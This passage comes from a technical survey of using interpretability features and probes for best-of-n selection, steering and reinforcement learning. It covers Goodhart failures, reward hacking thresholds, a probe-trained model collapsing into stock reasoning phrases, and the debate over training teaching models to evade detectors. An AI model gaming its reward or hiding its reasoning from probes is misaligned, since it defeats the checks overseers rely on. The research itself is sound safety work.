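The penalty grows for as long as there are too many retractions and shrinks when there are too few, so this is integral control.

PID Steering never measures the user's text at inference. The robot controller has an external sensor but did not reach its targets. Of the three systems, RLFR has the best evidence of a large improvement, and it reacts to the current answer, but it's uncertain how much of the improvement depends on that feedback.

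Goodfire also acknowledges that using interpretability to guide training could compromise it as an independent test of the finished model. It suggests using one set of techniques for training and another for testing. This would help if the two sets made different mistakes, but two different probes fitted to the same grader's labels could still share that grader's errors.

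## What happens when a feature is optimised too hard

A feature score can be accurate on ordinary outputs but misleading on the outputs that an optimiser picks for their high scores. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. How soon a feature score fails depends on how the optimiser uses it and on what the highest-scoring outputs are like.

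### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can fail. The *regressional* form occurs because a proxy equals the true outcome plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a large error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. The selected option is worse than the proxy predicts, though usually still better than a random choice. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure.

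In the *extremal* form, the relationship between proxy and outcome changes at extreme values. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low above the speed it was designed for. Suppose a probe has learned from ordinary biographies that cautious drafts are better supported. The highest-scoring draft about the minor botanist might then be so cautious that it contains no information. *Embedded Agency* notes that this form is harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range.

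In the *causal* form, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and outcome. For example, a teacher can raise a student's grade, which is a measure of learning, without the student learning anything. In the *adversarial* form, another agent responds to the measure to pursue its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that people began breeding cobras when British authorities in colonial India paid for dead ones.

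Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the regressional and extremal forms need only selection, so both can occur in best-of-n. They don't discuss activations, but activation steering seems to fit the causal form. Steering raises the feature's reading directly, as the teacher raises the grade, so $P(Y \mid do(F))$ can differ from $P(Y \mid F)$. A strong edit can also produce the extremal form by creating unfamiliar activations. By the same analogy, training a model on a feature score is close to the adversarial form, because the model itself changes in response to the score. Unlike the cobra breeders, the model need not have goals of its own.

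In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) applied the four forms to reward models. They attributed the eventual fall in quality mainly to the extremal form and expected no adversarial effects from the models of that time. They use "causal" more loosely than Manheim and Garrabrant do. If informative answers tend to be long, they count selecting for length as causal, even though nobody has changed the length of any answer.

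### How strongly best-of-n selects

A common measure of selection pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs after selection and the model's ordinary outputs. It is the logarithm of the factor by which selection changes an output's probability, averaged over the selected outputs.

For best-of-n, this has a simple formula. Let $u$ be an output's score quantile, so an output with $u = 0.99$ outscores 99% of what the model writes. An output wins if the other $n-1$ samples all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$. Since any of the $n$ samples could be the winner, selection multiplies the output's probability by $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm gives

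$$D_n = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 0.64 nats (units of the natural logarithm) at $n = 4$, 2.50 at $n = 32$ and 4.55 at $n = 256$. The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the formula as an upper bound for the general case.

The divergence grows slowly with $n$, but it adds up when a search makes several choices in a row. Choosing among four candidate paragraphs ten times in a row gives a divergence of about 6.4 nats, more than choosing once among 256 whole solutions.

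Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes with this pressure. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences to serve as proxies. With $d = \sqrt{D_n}$, the true outcome followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

which rises until $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and then falls. They chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their decline was slower. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using the divergence to compare different methods.

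A small divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. Wahi uses a standard inequality to show that if the proxy's errors span a range $M$, selection with divergence $D_n$ can change the average error by at most $M\sqrt{D_n/2}$. This bound is $0.56M$ for best-of-4 and $1.12M$ for best-of-32. The best-of-32 bound is uninformative because the average error can never change by more than $M$.

### When the highest scores stop being informative

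An example shows why the top of the score range matters so much. Suppose the score and the true outcome, both measured in standard deviations from their means, are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6. Outputs with score $s$ then have an average outcome of $0.6s$. The highest-scoring of 4 samples has an expected score of 1.03, so its expected outcome is 0.62.

If the correlation disappears within the top 1% of scores, outputs in that range might on average be as good as those at the 99th percentile, or they might be no better than average. The last three columns of the table give the expected outcome in each case.

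| $n$ | Divergence (nats) | Expected score | Normal throughout | Top 1% as good as the 99th percentile | Top 1% only average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 2.07 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.83 | 1.70 | 1.39 | 0.10 |

If outputs in the top 1% by feature score have only average outcomes, the outcome under best-of-n peaks at about 0.83 near $n = 20$, then loses almost all of its gain by $n = 256$. The selected output comes from the top 1% in 4% of cases at $n = 4$, 28% at $n = 32$ and 92% at $n = 256$. Yet the correlation over all outputs falls only from 0.60 to 0.56, so a check on ordinary outputs could easily miss the problem. If the top 1% are instead as good as outputs at the 99th percentile, the gains level off. Losing the correlation at the top therefore makes best-of-n harmful only if the outputs there are also worse than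 those just below them.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse this with the average outcome at each score quantile, $Q(u)$. The expected outcome of best-of-n is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

If the score is the true outcome plus an independent error, and the outcome has a maximum, the pattern depends on how the errors are distributed. With normally distributed errors, the outcome of best-of-n keeps improving as n grows. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, it levels off above the average. With still heavier tails, such as those of a Student's t distribution, it eventually returns to that of a random choice.

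An extreme score can come from a good output or from a large error. When errors are normally distributed, a very large error is much rarer than a slightly smaller one, so a good output is the more likely explanation. When the error distribution has heavy tails, an error of 10 may be almost as common as an error of 9, so quality has little effect on which outputs score highest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves a related result that proxy and outcome are negatively correlated among the highest scores when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the outcome's.

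Even normally distributed errors can make selection fail if their size depends on the quality of the draft. If a probe scores good drafts consistently but bad drafts erratically, the very highest scores will mostly belong to bad drafts, and best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random. In one such simulation by Gui and colleagues, selection failed even though the score ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time.

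### Hacking thresholds and four possible curves

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point where stronger selection starts to reduce the true outcome the *hacking threshold*. For best-of-n it is a particular number of samples. They describe four possible curves as selection gets stronger:

- the true outcome keeps improving;
- it improves up to the hacking threshold and then declines;
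- it declines at first and then improves;
- it declines from the start.

The best-of-n curve can have more than one turning point, although their theorem rules this out for every relationship between score and outcome. One counterexample is a task where an output is correct if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. By the formula for $V(n)$, accuracy is then 40% with one sample, 61% with 3, 5% with 45 and 63% with 1,000, so the curve turns twice. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version of the theorem, that the curve has no more turning points than $Q$. The four curves therefore cover every case in which $Q$ turns at most once.

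HedgeTune, the algorithm Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the threshold directly. It takes a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true outcomes, converts the scores to quantiles and solves

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0$$

The left side is proportional to the slope of $V$ at $n$. The factor $1 + n \ln u$ is positive only for quantiles $u$ above $e^{-1/n}$, or about the 97th percentile at $n = 32$. The equation therefore holds at the $n$ where the highest-scoring outputs are no longer good enough to justify increasing $n$ further.

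The same approach can tune two gentler variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws $n$ outputs and picks output $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s_i}$. A small $\lambda$ makes the choice almost uniformly random, and a large one makes it almost the same as best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. Since $\mu$ can be any positive number, changing it adjusts the strength of selection continuously.

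Khalaf and colleagues show that Best-of-Poisson is also nearly optimal when scores are uniformly distributed. It needs at most 0.007 nats more divergence than the best possible method to reach the same expected score. That method samples each output $y$ in proportion to $\pi(y)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}$, where $\pi(y)$ is its ordinary probability. Doing this exactly is impractical for a language model, because it requires a sum over every possible continuation. Best-of-Poisson can still over-optimise a bad proxy score, just as best-of-n can, so somebody has to choose $\mu$ well.

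In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy equal to the true outcome except among the highest scores, where a higher score meant a worse outcome. When only the top 5% were affected, well-tuned soft selection improved the expected outcome by about 10% over best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. In tests with small trained reward models, tuning avoided the decline where there was one. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was to choose at random. The main drawback of HedgeTune is that it needs true outcomes. Anyone who has them can also calculate $V(n)$ for a range of values of $n$ and choose the best.

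### An exact model with five outputs

Wahi's September 2026 paper contains a model small enough to check by hand. Its generator can produce only five outputs, and the proxy scores the two rarest too highly.

| Output | Probability | True outcome | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

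If $F_i$ is the total probability of output $i$ and all outputs with lower scores, best-of-n returns output $i$ with probability $F_i^n - F_{i-1}^n$. Applying this formula to Wahi's values gives the following averages.

| $n$ | Proxy score | True outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 32 | 0.899 | 0.491 |
| 256 | 0.978 | 0.183 |
| 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

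The true outcome rises to 0.680 at $n = 8$, where the selected output is usually c. As the pool grows, it more often contains d and then e, and the true outcome falls towards 0.100. The proxy score rises throughout.

Wahi also tests a proxy that overrates the most common output, a, which has a true outcome of zero. The true outcome of the selected outputs then falls from the start, from 0.309 to 0.179 with only two samples, although the divergence of best-of-2 is at most 0.19 nats. Misscoring a common output can therefore do more damage under weak selection than misscoring a rare one does under much stronger selection. The numbers are invented, but the results are exact, and they show that which outputs are misscored can matter more than how far selection moves the model's outputs.

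### A robot policy reranked by SAE features

The most direct test of over-optimising SAE features at inference is *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a paper on the website of the machine learning conference ICML 2026. It studies Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot arm, in simulation. The model's SAE features tracked the task and its current phase, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers used these features as a reward without further training. At each decision, the program sampled several short sequences of actions and executed the one with the highest SAE reward.

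The reranker found sequences with much higher SAE rewards than randomly chosen ones, but the robot completed the task in only one of four episodes. Choosing sequences at random and choosing them by the score of a random feature each also led to one success in four. The original model succeeded in all four episodes, and the researchers' sampling procedure without reranking succeeded in three.

With only four episodes, reranking by SAE reward would succeed at most once in 18% of tests even if its true success rate were 60%. The 95% confidence interval for one success in four is about 1% to 81%. Even the difference between one success in four and four in four is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, $p = 0.14$). The researchers also report results on episodes where the original model always succeeded, so no reranker could have improved on it.

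The result is also not clearly over-optimisation. Random reranking did just as badly, so something in the reranking procedure may have disrupted the robot's movements regardless of the score. There is no curve showing that weaker selection would have helped. The experiment does show that a feature reward can rise a lot without visible benefit, and that the feature's association with success in the pilot did not make it useful for choosing actions.

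### Why some curves keep rising

Other studies found no decline within the range they tested. In Prasad and colleagues' repair experiment, the success rate was still rising at $n = 256$. Gui and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500 from a Qwen model and ranked them with four reward models. When the reward models received both question and answer in the usual format, none of the curves showed a statistically supported decline.

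The task alone does not explain the difference. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) also used GSM8K, but with a different generator and reward model, and accuracy peaked at 79.3% before falling to 71.5% at $n = 512$. A larger reward model isn't always safer. Gui and colleagues examined public data with 32 responses to each prompt, covering five tasks and 13 reward models. In six of the 65 combinations, all for code generation, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average. One of these reward models has 340 billion parameters, and using it to choose among 32 programs gave a result 7.6 percentage points worse than choosing at random.

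The format of the input can matter too. When Gui and colleagues showed a reward model only the answers to the MATH-500 problems, accuracy peaked at 4 samples instead of 64 and had fallen 6 points by 256. There was no clear evidence of a decline when they hid the question but kept the usual conversation format, so the missing question cannot be the whole explanation. The tail of the score distribution therefore depends on the combination of generator, scorer, task and format, and results from one combination may not apply to another.

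Prasad and colleagues probably benefited from having fitted their probes to hundreds of thousands of graded repairs by the same model, because even the best of 256 repairs was then likely to resemble something in the training data. The robot's features, by contrast, had only been associated with success in a small pilot, and the program had to choose repeatedly as the robot's situation changed.

Less reassuringly, selection may have increasingly favoured repairs that exploited the mistakes of Gemini, which supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their set-up, which cannot detect differences between the labels and what people really want.

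A rising curve is also weak evidence about larger pools. Gui and colleagues prove that if two scores differ only in how good their top fraction $\delta$ of outputs is, their best-of-n results differ by at most $1 - (1-\delta)^n$ times the range of possible outcomes. A defect in the top 0.01% could therefore change the result by at most 2.5% of that range at $n = 256$, but by up to 63% at $n = 10{,}000$.

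### Remedies during inference

One remedy is to distrust high scores on unfamiliar outputs. Yu and colleagues train a small network $P$ to predict the activations $T$ that the reward model computes in one of its layers. The training data are ordinary responses from the generating model and need no labels. On an unusual response, $P$ should predict badly, so they subtract its error from the score:

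$$s'(y) = s(y) - \lambda \lVert P(y) - T(y) \rVert^2$$

The method is called *caution*. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the best $n$ and at $n = 512$. The generator was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and $P$ was trained only on GSM8K. BigBench-Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best $n$ | GSM8K, $n=512$ | MATH-500, best $n$ | MATH-500, $n=512$ | BigBench-Hard, best $n$ | BigBench-Hard, $n=512$ |
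|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard. But choosing the most familiar response, without using the reward, worked almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks. The reward therefore added little in these tests, and a more accurate reward model might have benefited less from the penalty. The reward model's activations did make the penalty more effective. On GSM8K at $n = 512$, the penalty based on the reward model gave 79.8%, compared with 72.9% for a penalty based on predicting the outputs of a random network.

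Caution addresses rare errors, such as outputs d and e in Wahi's model. It can't be expected to help when the scorer overrates a common output, because that output is familiar. Caution could also reject a correct but unusual solution.

Tail calibration checks whether the highest-scoring outputs are any good. Gui and colleagues measure how much the average true outcome above a quantile $\tau$ exceeds the overall average $\mu$:

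$$T_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 Q(u)\,du - \mu$$

They calculated this on one half of the data for each combination of task and reward model. If it was negative, they used the same half to choose a lower cap on $n$, then tested the cap on the other half. The method improved average accuracy over always using 32 samples by only 0.85 points across all 65 combinations, but by 9.2 points in the six with bad tails. A form of soft best-of-n that uses only the ranks of the scores did almost as well, with gains of 0.68 and 9.2 points.

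Tail calibration had an AUC of 0.983 for identifying cases where a limit would help. An ordinary measure of ranking accuracy reached 0.972, and the difference could be due to chance. A limit clearly helped in only nine of the 130 halves, so the AUC for any method is uncertain. The shape of the score distribution alone was useless, with an AUC of 0.355, so identifying these cases evidently requires labels for the true outcome.

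The labels must cover the high-scoring outputs that selection favours. At $n = 256$, half of the winners score above the 99.7th percentile, so a random sample of 1,000 labelled outputs would contain only about three from that region. It is more efficient to generate a large pool, label its highest-scoring outputs and compare them with a small random sample.

The simplest remedy is to cap $n$, which needs no labels, though labels help to choose the cap. In the worked example with normal distributions, stopping at 32 samples instead of 256 loses 0.46 standard deviations of improvement if the score is reliable throughout. If outputs with the top 1% of scores are only average, stopping at 32 gives a result 0.70 standard deviations better. It also cuts the computation needed for generation to an eighth. By Gui and colleagues' bound, a defect only in the top 0.1% of scores can lower the average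 outcome by at most about 3% of its range with 32 samples, compared with 23% with 256. The cap protects much less against errors on common outputs, which can make even the second sample harmful.

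## Training a model on the features used to judge it

Selection and editing do not change the model's weights, so its ordinary behaviour returns as soon as they stop. Training on a feature score does change the weights, which determine the activations used to compute the score. The model may then score higher by writing better text, by writing text that the probe wrongly scores highly, or by producing different activations for the same text.

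### How a score changes the weights

Let $\phi$ be the model's weights and $x_\phi(y)$ its activation over an output $y$. One method adds the score $s$ to the training objective and differentiates through the probe:

$$\nabla_\phi\, s(x_\phi(y)) = \left(\frac{\partial x_\phi(y)}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla s(x)$$

The text $y$ stays fixed here, so the update pushes the text's activation in the direction the probe rewards, whether or not the text deserves a higher score. This is a permanent version of the gradient edit used in steering.

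Reinforcement learning uses only the value of the score. It samples several outputs and changes the weights in the direction

$$\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y_i)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score and $\pi_\phi(y_i)$ is the probability of output $y_i$. Outputs with above-average scores become more likely, but the method never calculates how to change the activations to raise the score. The activations may still drift as the weights change. If the probe reads the model in training, this drift affects later scores.

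Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, whose weights never change, prevents this. The copy's activations depend only on the text, so the model being trained can raise its score only by writing something different. The new text could be a true correction or a false one that the probe scores too highly.

### Chosen outputs as training data

A feature can also influence the weights if nobody uses its score as a reward. Suppose a developer generates answers with best-of-n and later fine-tunes the model on the winners. Let $F(s)$ be the share of the original model's outputs that score at most $s$. The winner then scores at most $s$ with probability $F(s)^n$. If the model learns to reproduce the winners exactly and the developer repeats the process, then after $k$ rounds a single output satisfies

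$$P(\text{score} \le s) = F(s)^{n^k}$$

With $n = 4$, four rounds have the same effect as best-of-256 on the original model. A developer who keeps $n$ small to avoid over-optimisation could therefore lose that protection by training on the results. Real fine-tuning reproduces its examples imperfectly, so the equivalence will not be exact. Fine-tuning can also change the model's behaviour on prompts where nobody selected anything.

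Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested a related arrangement in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project report for a Stanford course. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle, and only the four that a correctness probe scored highest could affect the update. The reward itself came from a program that checks the arithmetic exactly.

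On new puzzles, the model's first answer was correct 59.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% after ordinary training, a difference that could be due to chance. The probe did change the model's writing, even though its score was never part of the reward. The average number of answers per solution fell from 1.83 to 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the model learned to commit to an answer early, but an average of 0.91 also means that at least 9% of the solutions contained no answer.

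### How RLFR trains the model

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma for 360 steps on rewards for repairing its false claims. Each step used a batch built as follows:

1. The current model answers 32 prompts 16 times each.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the 512 answers. The localisation and classification probes use its activations to find suspicious claims, and the program keeps 1,024 of them.
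3. The current model writes 32 responses to each claim, or 32,768 in total.
4. The frozen copy reads the responses, and the correction and retraction probes score its activations. The frozen copy also answers written questions about the form of each response.
5. The program subtracts the average reward for the same claim from each response's reward and updates the model.

Over the whole run this comes to about 11.8 million scored responses. The reward is a product of legibility $L$, relevance $S$ and the probability $p$ that the probe assigns to success:

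$$r_{\text{correction}} = L\,S\,p_c, \qquad r_{\text{retraction}} = 0.65\,L\,S\,(p_r - \lambda)$$

$L$ and $S$ are 0 or 1, and $\lambda$ is the penalty that keeps retractions near 40% of repairs. The program keeps $p_c$ and $p_r - \lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.95. It also makes a few exceptions to the simple product. An illegible response gets −0.2, and a correction that is too vague earns at most 0.65. With no penalty and a probe score of 0.8, a precise correction earns 0.80 and a retraction 0.52. The legibility and relevance checks don't test whether a correction is true, so a clear, specific but false one passes both.

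Another penalty discouraged the model from moving far from a reference copy. The program replaced that copy with the current model every 192 steps, so the penalty did not constrain the model to stay near the original Gemma for the whole run.

The table shows results over the course of training, with one response per claim and no insertions. The percentages are the share of false claims that the monitor caught. All values are averages over three random seeds.

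| Training step | Successfully corrected (%) | Correctly retracted (%) | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 12.9 | 17.5 |
| 60 | 2.6 | 50.3 | 17.5 |
| 96 | 9.9 | 20.9 | 17.3 |
| 180 | 12.4 | 31.9 | 16.4 |
| 360 | 16.5 | 35.7 | 15.8 |

The model first learned to retract claims, which is easier than correcting them. After 60 steps, it correctly retracted half of the caught claims but corrected fewer than at the start. This pattern had reversed by step 96, probably because of the penalty on retractions. The early shift toward retraction is a mild example of a model finding the easiest source of reward, which the designers had anticipated.

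The last column is more surprising, because the reward covered only the repairs, not the answers. Training the model to repair false claims apparently also made it write slightly fewer of them, which selecting among repairs could not have done. This side effect was welcome, but it means that training on a feature can change behaviour that the reward does not cover.

Prasad and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the data behind the correction and retraction probes. The number of updates suggests they used only the roughly 176,000 successful repairs. With the monitor and insertions, the fine-tuned model reduced hallucinations by 39%, compared with 58% for the full system. Without insertions, the reductions were 10% and 31%. Reinforcement learning had used nearly 70 times as many responses, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of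 training. The fine-tuned model was also evaluated with only one seed. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own written grades made the model hallucinate more, but the researchers did not repeat that experiment with the final method.

The probes made this much feedback affordable. Computing rewards for the first 300 steps took 128 graphics processors about 12.4 hours and cost roughly a ninetieth of the estimate for the external grader. Because the probes cost so much less, a model can be optimised against them for far longer than anyone would be likely to pay for with the grader, so errors in the probes matter more.

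### Did the probes still work afterwards?

Running the frozen copy alongside the trained model would double the memory needed for weights in use, so Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes would work on the trained model's activations instead. They generated 32 repairs per claim and used the probes to select among them, once with each model's activations. The selected repair succeeded for 55.5% of caught claims with the original Gemma's activations and 55.3% with the trained model's. They conclude that the probes rank repairs equally well on both models. They describe the test as using one seed, but their full results list three, and these percentages average all three.

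The test could not easily detect a worse ranking. A single response succeeded 52.2% of the time, so selection added only about 3 points, and with one of the seeds it did not help at all. A majority vote also chose between correction and retraction before the probes ranked anything. Comparing both sets of scores with the graded outcomes of the same repairs would be a stronger test.

The result is also weak evidence about whether a model would learn to hide information from a probe. The reward came from a frozen copy, so changing the trained model's own activations could not raise it. The two models also remained similar, with an average divergence of less than 0.02 nats per token on factual claims.

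Tests of other abilities showed little damage. The table gives scores in per cent. The first column contains Google's published results for the original model, where available.

| Benchmark | Original, published | Original, measured | After RLFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| PIQA | | 78.1 | 78.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| ARC-Easy | | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| WinoGrande | | 76.6 | 76.6 |
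| BigBench-Hard | 85.7 | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| MMLU | 71.9 | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| MATH | 83.8 | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.4 | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| GPQA | | 26.3 | 27.3 |

The 2-point drop on MMLU is probably real, since that benchmark has about 14,000 questions. The other changes are no larger than 1 point. However, the model scored far below its published results on MATH, BigBench-Hard and GSM8K. Prasad and colleagues suggest that differences in prompting, answer extraction and scoring explain the gap. If many correct answers went uncounted, these three tests could also have missed a loss of ability.

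Gemini compared answers from the original and trained models and chose the trained model's in 508 of 999 pairs. This suggests that overall quality stayed about the same, and that a 10% fall in unsupported claims is too small for such a comparison to detect, even though accuracy was one of the criteria.

### A probe that helped selection and failed as a reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy got a very different result when they used their correctness probe as the only reward. This linear probe reads one activation, at the marker that ends the model's reasoning. It separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUC of 0.98. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0% when the probe was used to choose the best of 16 solutions.

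They then trained the same model for 100 steps to increase the probe's score. The exact checker recorded the results but did not affect the updates.

| Training step | Average probe score | Accuracy in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57.2 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58.2 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 52.8 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 38.5 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32.1 |

Accuracy fell by 25 percentage points during training while the probe score approached its maximum. On new puzzles, the share of correct first answers fell more, from 55.0% to 23.6%. One reason for the difference may be that the checker gives 0.1 points for a wrong but readable answer, which would make the decline in the training figures smaller.

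In a second run, which started from a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, the failure began almost immediately. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted stock features of careful reasoning in the model's solutions, such as "step by step", "therefore" and numbered steps. After training on the probe, every solution contained at least three, compared with 15% of solutions after training on the exact checker. The correlation between the number of these features and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03. One solution introduced a step-by-step analysis but then used the number 97 twice, which the rules forbid.

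Several differences might explain why RLFR did not collapse in this way. Yeung and Ramaswamy also read the probe from a separate copy of the model, but they reloaded that copy from the latest version in each round. Reloading alone is unlikely to explain the failure, because the stock phrases are in the text and a permanently frozen copy would have processed them too.

The training data for the probes may matter more. The Countdown probe was trained on few wrong solutions written in a careful style. Most of the corrections used to train RLFR's correction probe were failures, and many of those were presumably fluent. RLFR also checked the form of each response and penalised drift more heavily, and its model was more than 20 times larger. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

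Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried multiplying the probe score by the exact checker's score. This avoided the collapse because a wrong answer could then score at most 0.1. RLFR's product doesn't guarantee that wrong answers score low, since its other factors measure form. A designer with a reliable check on the truth can limit the harm from a bad probe this way, but has less need for the probe.

The students report that pushing activations along the probe's direction did not affect accuracy before training on the probe. After training, at one of three strengths, accuracy was 8.3 points higher with this push than with a push in a random direction. They infer that training made the probe's direction partly causal. But each condition had fewer than 100 solutions, so the difference is about eight solutions and may be chance. At the highest strength, accuracy was lower with the probe's direction than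 with the random one.

### The dispute over training on interpretability

In some experiments, models trained against a detector have kept the unwanted behaviour but stopped triggering the detector. This possibility was central to a dispute in early 2026, prompted partly by Goodfire's plan to use interpretability during training.

One side wants developers to use interpretability only to test models, not to train them. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces thoughts that are harder to detect. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called such training "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. On this view, developers who used it would lose their means of detecting misbehaviour just when they needed it.

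A critic of *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay from February 2026, also argues that developers who train on behaviour can still inspect the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. But if they train on the activations and the warning signs disappear, the model may have improved or learned to hide the signs, and there is no deeper level to inspect. The critic expects companies to use any method that seems to work unless somebody has already shown that it causes concealment.

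The essay defends research on the question without claiming that developers should use the results. It argues that all training optimises some proxy, and that whether internal proxies are worse than behavioural ones is an empirical question. Some goals may also be easier to specify through internals, such as that a model should not behave well only because it has detected a test. The essay also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as the final test, since no existing lie detector seems trustworthy. The author's reply to critics adds that interpretability includes many tools, so defeating a linear probe need not defeat the others.

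The essay raises more concern about repeatedly refitting a probe during training. A model that defeats one fixed probe may still contain the information in a form that a new probe can read. If developers keep fitting new probes and training on them, they may eventually make the information unreadable. There is no agreement about which training method is safer. The essay expresses less concern about training that does not differentiate through the probe, but a commenter suspects that reinforcement learning is worse, because evasion learned that way might work against more probes.

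A third position is that the risk depends on how well the feature captures the mechanism behind the behaviour. A model can easily produce stock phrases without the behaviour, so a feature that tracks them fails quickly. If the model needs the measured information for its own computation, hiding it could make the model less capable. The incentive to fool the feature also matters. When a model can do well in training by behaving as intended, the feature only has to be harder to fool than that behaviour is to learn. Prasad and colleagues say that this was the case for RLFR, but they accept that further optimisation might change it. The position is reasonable but hard to apply in advance, because few interpretability studies establish the mechanism well enough.

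*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts the case against training language models in this way, unless interpretability becomes so robust that bad thoughts can't go undetected. Byrnes defends a different design, based on the human brain. People can feel distress merely from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so he infers that the brain's reward depends on internal beliefs. In his account, reward changes desires while a separate process trains beliefs to predict the world, so the reward can't directly corrupt the beliefs it depends on.

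Byrnes soon added a qualification. Suppose such a system already has two deceptive plans, only one of which triggers an alarm. Training on the alarm would not directly create the other plan, but if the system happened to try it, the reward would reinforce it. The same reasoning applies to RLFR. Its frozen copy protects the activations that the probe reads, but if the model happens to write a false correction that the probe scores highly, training will make similar corrections more common.

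Goodfire concedes that the simplest way of differentiating through a probe teaches the model to fool it. It responds by citing its use of a frozen copy and the probes' continued accuracy on the trained model. It proposes using separate tools for training and testing, and would reserve the resource-intensive ones, such as automated interpretability agents, for a thorough test before release. It acknowledges that today's most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how independent the two sets can be. Goodfire describes all solutions to this problem as hypothetical for now.

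The argument for holding detectors out of training is weaker for factual claims than for deception. Prasad and colleagues could measure hallucinations by searching the web, a check that does not depend on Gemma's activations. Nobody can look up whether a model intends to deceive, so losing an internal detector of deception would do more harm. RLFR's success is therefore limited evidence about the uses that worry critics most.

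### What follows for use at inference

A feature held out of training as a test can still be used for selection and steering, because neither changes the weights. A second probe should work as well on the unedited model as before. But the score used to choose an output cannot also show that the output is good, because selection favours outputs the probe wrongly scores highly as well as good ones. Keeping the feature as a test also requires keeping the outputs it selected out of later training data. Developers therefore need a record of those outputs, including any that users publish or another team reuses.

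Those who favour research on this kind of training can first test a feature at inference, which takes less compute. Best-of-n with increasing $n$ can reveal errors among the feature's highest scores before any training. A feature that passes this test may still fail in training. The Countdown probe was useful for choosing among 16 solutions, but training made the model write in the rewarded style every time, and 16 samples from the original model would rarely have shown that style to the same extent.

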